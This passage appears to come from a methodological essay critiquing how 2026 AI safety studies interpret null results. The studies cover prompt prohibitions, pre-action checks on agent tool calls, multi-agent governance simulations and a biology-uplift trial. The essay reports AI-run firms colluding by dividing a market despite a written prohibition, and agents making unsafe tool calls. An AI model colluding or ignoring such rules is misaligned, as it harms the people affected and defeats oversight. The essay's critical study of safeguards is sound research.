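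The overall scores don't settle whether the fixed rules are enough on their own, although the abstract says the comparison "confirms that hard constraints alone are insufficient". Full governance scored only 0.011 higher than the rules alone (uncorrected p = 0.22), and an interval based on the reported effect size runs from about −0.005 to +0.027. Autonomy was clearly higher under full governance (0.989 against 0.965), but the weaker doses may explain that better than the scoring stage does.

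They also describe governed results with many rule-breaking campaigns on offer as "statistically indistinguishable" from those with few. They report no test for this, and the comparison seems to rest on one run of each, with cooperation at 0.770 in one and 0.766 in the other.

### Corrections when the hoped-for result is a null

Holm's version of the correction, which Rehm used, multiplies only the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni's.

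These corrections make it harder to claim an effect, so when researchers hope to find no effect, they make the preferred result easier to get. For example, in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) ran 54 episodes to test whether hostile system prompts made Claude models behave worse towards other agents. None of 19 comparisons was significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, and they took this as evidence that the models' alignment is robust.

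With 19 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0026. Even if each comparison could use all 54 episodes, split evenly, an effect would have to be a little over one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, so the result is compatible with moderate harm on many of the 19 measures. Aiersilan and Savitt say in their limitations that the small samples reduced the study's power, but they keep the word "robust" in the main text.

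A team could exploit the correction for multiple comparisons by adding outcomes until no effect remains significant. The remedy is to apply the correction to equivalence tests, as Cheng and colleagues did in their audit of agents that exchange caches. Each additional claim of "no effect" then needs stronger evidence.

### "No reliable improvement" from a written prohibition

In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms sell two products in such a market. Firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' output with what competing firms would produce.

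The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, each firm's prompt included a prohibition on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market, issued warnings and fines, and could suspend a firm.

| Regime | Mean grade | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No governance | 3.10 | 45 of 90 (50.0%) |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 40 of 90 (44.4%) |
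| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |

According to the abstract, the written prohibition "yields no reliable improvement", which illustrates that such prohibitions don't bind agents under pressure to optimise. The first claim is accurate, but the second needs evidence that any effect is small, and the study reports no interval estimate or p-value comparing the prohibition with no governance.

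Based on the counts, severe collusion fell by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 9-point rise to a 20-point fall. A 20-point fall would mean that a few lines of text had reduced severe collusion by 40%. The study would have needed about 385 runs per regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%.

Those calculations treat the 90 runs as independent, but the runs come from six configurations, with 15 runs each. Three configurations use the same model for both firms (Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three each pair two of these models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sensibly treat the configuration as the unit of analysis when they generalise across models. Even six may overstate the number of independent units, since only three models are involved.

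The comparison uses a sign-flip test. If a regime has no effect, each configuration's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of those patterns that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The two most extreme patterns have all six signs the same, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. Monitoring and sanctions reduced collusion in all six configurations, which gives this minimum value.

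The written prohibition also needed to help in all six models to reach significance. It helped in four, and the same test gives p of about 0.59. The largest changes were in opposite directions. The mean grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. These may be real differences between the models, but a rough test of whether the six effects differ gives p of about 0.2, so they could also be noise.

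Severe collusion was 39 points lower with monitoring and sanctions than with the written prohibition (interval about 27 to 50 points), which is strong evidence that the two kinds of governance differ. The sanctions regime also told firms their current status every round, so the fines may not account for the whole reduction. The data are less conclusive about whether the prohibition works at all. With these three models, this particular prohibition probably didn't cut severe collusion by more than 20 points, and may have cut it by 10 or not at all.

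### Different scenarios and agents that cannot respond

Aiersilan and Savitt's main experiments use SWARM, their simulation of a market where scripted agents trade. SWARM estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful. Toxicity is the average of this probability over accepted interactions, and welfare is the total benefit to the agents. They report that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% "without improving safety".

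That comparison is between two scenarios that differ in much more than governance:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the harm from a bad interaction | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181.4 | 108.5 |

The strict scenario has an extra opportunist and an agent that tries to do as much harm as possible. Equal toxicity could mean that governance did nothing or that it offset the effect of the worse agents. Distinguishing the two requires a run with the strict scenario's agents and payoffs but no governance. Without that run, we also can't tell how much of the 40% fall in welfare is due to governance.

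Their other experiments are more informative because they change one setting at a time. One varies the circuit breaker, which freezes an agent when its toxicity passes a threshold. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, with toxicity at 0.327. The strict scenario's threshold of 0.35 lowered toxicity to 0.300 and reduced welfare by 26%. With five seeds per setting, the interval for the toxicity reduction is about 0.011 to 0.042.

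At least one part of strict governance seems to have improved safety, though it had a considerable downside. The true reduction in toxicity is probably smaller than the observed one, because 0.35 was the best of the five thresholds tested. The pattern is also odd, since thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 both gave toxicity of about 0.333. Aiersilan and Savitt call 0.35 the best setting, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract.

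Another experiment charged agents for a share of the harm they caused. Toxicity was 0.3150, with a standard deviation of 0.0062, at all six levels of the charge from 0% to 100%. Real behaviour would hardly ever produce figures that agree to four decimal places. Welfare fell almost linearly, by about 33 units for each increase of 10 percentage points in the charge. The agents evidently had the same interactions every time and just paid more for them.

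More seeds would not help, because the agents followed scripts that took no account of the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt note in their limitations that the agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as accounting penalties and can't adapt. In a companion experiment they cite, which combined the charge with an adaptive acceptance rule, toxicity fell by 34%. The original finding therefore holds only for agents that cannot respond to incentives, where it is true by construction.

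Raising the probability of an audit from 0% to 50% also barely changed toxicity (0.2985 versus 0.2998). Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be saturated at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too weak. Saturation can't be the reason, because toxicity was almost the same with no audits as with a 5% chance of one. A stronger penalty probably wouldn't deter a scripted agent either.

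### A second layer with little to do

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested safeguards for AI agents that use tools. One evaluates the agent's text and stops the tool call if the text looks unsafe. Another, the pre-action check, evaluates the proposed tool call itself. A third, plan revision, gives the agent the reason the pre-action check blocked its call and lets it try another plan. Verma et al. ran 400 scenarios with four models in each condition.

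| Safeguards active | Unsafe tool use | p-value against none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6% | |
| Text check | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Pre-action check | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Pre-action check and plan revision | 7.1% | 0.007 |

Only the conditions with a pre-action check had significant results, and Verma and colleagues end by recommending a move from text-only evaluation towards enforcement on actions. But the text check and the pre-action check differ by 0.4 points, and they report p = 0.744 for that difference. It is also an average over four models, and the results vary widely between them. The text check did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.4% unsafe against 6.8%), while the pre-action check did better with the other three. Verma and colleagues note this reversal and advise choosing the safeguard to suit the model, which the data support better than a general preference for either check.

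Adding plan revision to the pre-action check lowered unsafe tool use by another 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.614). The check may already prevent most of the unsafe tool use that plan revision would prevent, or the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

The study was too small to detect a modest benefit from plan revision. The published percentages fit about 1,000 runs per condition better than the stated 1,600, since every model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, or one run in 250. The rates may cover only some of the scenarios, however. With 1,000 runs, the interval for the benefit is about −1.7 to +2.9 percentage points. A benefit at the upper end would remove more than a third of the remaining unsafe actions.

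Even a larger study might not find much, because plan revision begins only after the check has blocked an unsafe call. The layer can therefore lower unsafe tool use only if the agent would otherwise have done something else unsafe after the block. There were only 31 revision attempts in the whole condition. The layer's more natural purpose is to help the agent finish the task safely, so a better outcome measure would be the share of blocked runs that end in a safe, completed task.

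The design doesn't test for redundancy either. That would need a condition with plan revision but no pre-action check, which is impossible here because revision starts only when the check blocks a call. Plan revision rarely had anything to act on, and its effect on unsafe actions is unknown but probably small.

Verma and colleagues also say the safeguards had "zero impact on task completion". Completion was 70.2% without safeguards and 70.8% with the pre-action check. Even with all 1,600 runs, the interval for that difference is about −2.6 to +3.8 points. Losing two completed tasks in a hundred could matter to a company with millions of tasks, so the paper should have given the interval instead of "zero".

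### Calling an ineffective mechanism redundant

People who know that a redundant safeguard can produce a null result may make the opposite mistake and defend every ineffective safeguard as a backup. Unless someone has tested the safeguard with the others off, calling it redundant is as much a guess as calling it useless.

The experiment that varied SWARM's audit rate doesn't establish whether audits were redundant, because no arm had audits alone and audits can't deter scripted agents. The experiment seems to have kept the strict scenario's tax and circuit breaker on, so the circuit breaker may already have been stopping the agents that audits would have caught. A proper test would switch the circuit breaker off and use agents that can change their behaviour.

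The written prohibition on collusion does have the necessary arm, a regime in which it was the only governance. Severe collusion fell by 5.6 points in that regime, compared with 44.4 for monitoring and sanctions. An operator who kept the prohibition as a backup in case the monitoring failed would be relying on an effect that may be zero. Keeping a few lines in a prompt takes almost no effort, but it would be unwise to count them as a second safeguard when working out how many failures the system can withstand.

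### A trial that bears on policy

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The result matters for policy because AI companies and governments want to know whether models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Of the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI help completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

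The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. AI could therefore have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. With about 76 people per arm, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised completion from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling would have taken roughly 320 people per arm.

Completing every task was so rare that the main outcome provided little evidence about smaller benefits. Another analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after the trial, and the interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times as much success.

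The completion rate among people with AI help in the trial was probably below 13%, so, reassuringly, models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work under these conditions. The trial doesn't show whether AI left a small chance of success unchanged, raised it by half or doubled it. A policy that depends on AI giving no meaningful help would need to define how much help is meaningful. If the threshold is a doubling, this trial can't show whether AI reached it. It also can't show what newer models would do.

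### What to report with a null

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. It recommends reporting exact p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and using graded descriptions of the evidence instead of "significant" and "non-significant". Its template for claims requires the population and task, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the period studied. The stronger the claim, the more outsiders should be able to verify, including that the researchers registered their plan before collecting data.

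The framework also sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This reduces false positives, but a study needs about 70% more participants than at 0.05 to have the same power. If researchers adopt the stricter threshold without larger samples, they will get more null results that people could misread. Its authors say the framework still needs expert review and pilot testing.

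For an experiment on a safeguard or a governance mechanism, the report of a null should contain:

- the smallest effect that would matter and the reason for choosing it, registered before the first run
- the counts in every arm, and the number of independent units behind them (models, teams or tasks)
- the effect with its confidence interval, and an equivalence or non-inferiority test if the claim is that the effect is negligible
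- the minimum detectable effect, and the lowest p-value the test could have given after correction
- evidence that the mechanism had cases to act on and that the agents were able to respond to it
- which other mechanisms were active in each arm, and what happened when this one was the only one
- the number of comparisons made and the result for each model.

Only the registered margin can't be supplied afterwards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues predicted in advance that a written prohibition would not "materially suppress collusion", but they gave no number for "materially". The 90% interval for its effect on severe collusion runs from a 7-point rise to an 18-point fall. That result would have supported the prediction if the margin had been 20 points, but with a margin of 10 they would have had to report: "In a two-firm market run by three AI models, a written prohibition changed severe collusion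 by −5.6 points (95% interval −20 to +9) compared with no governance. We had set 10 points as the smallest reduction that would matter, and we cannot rule out one of that size."
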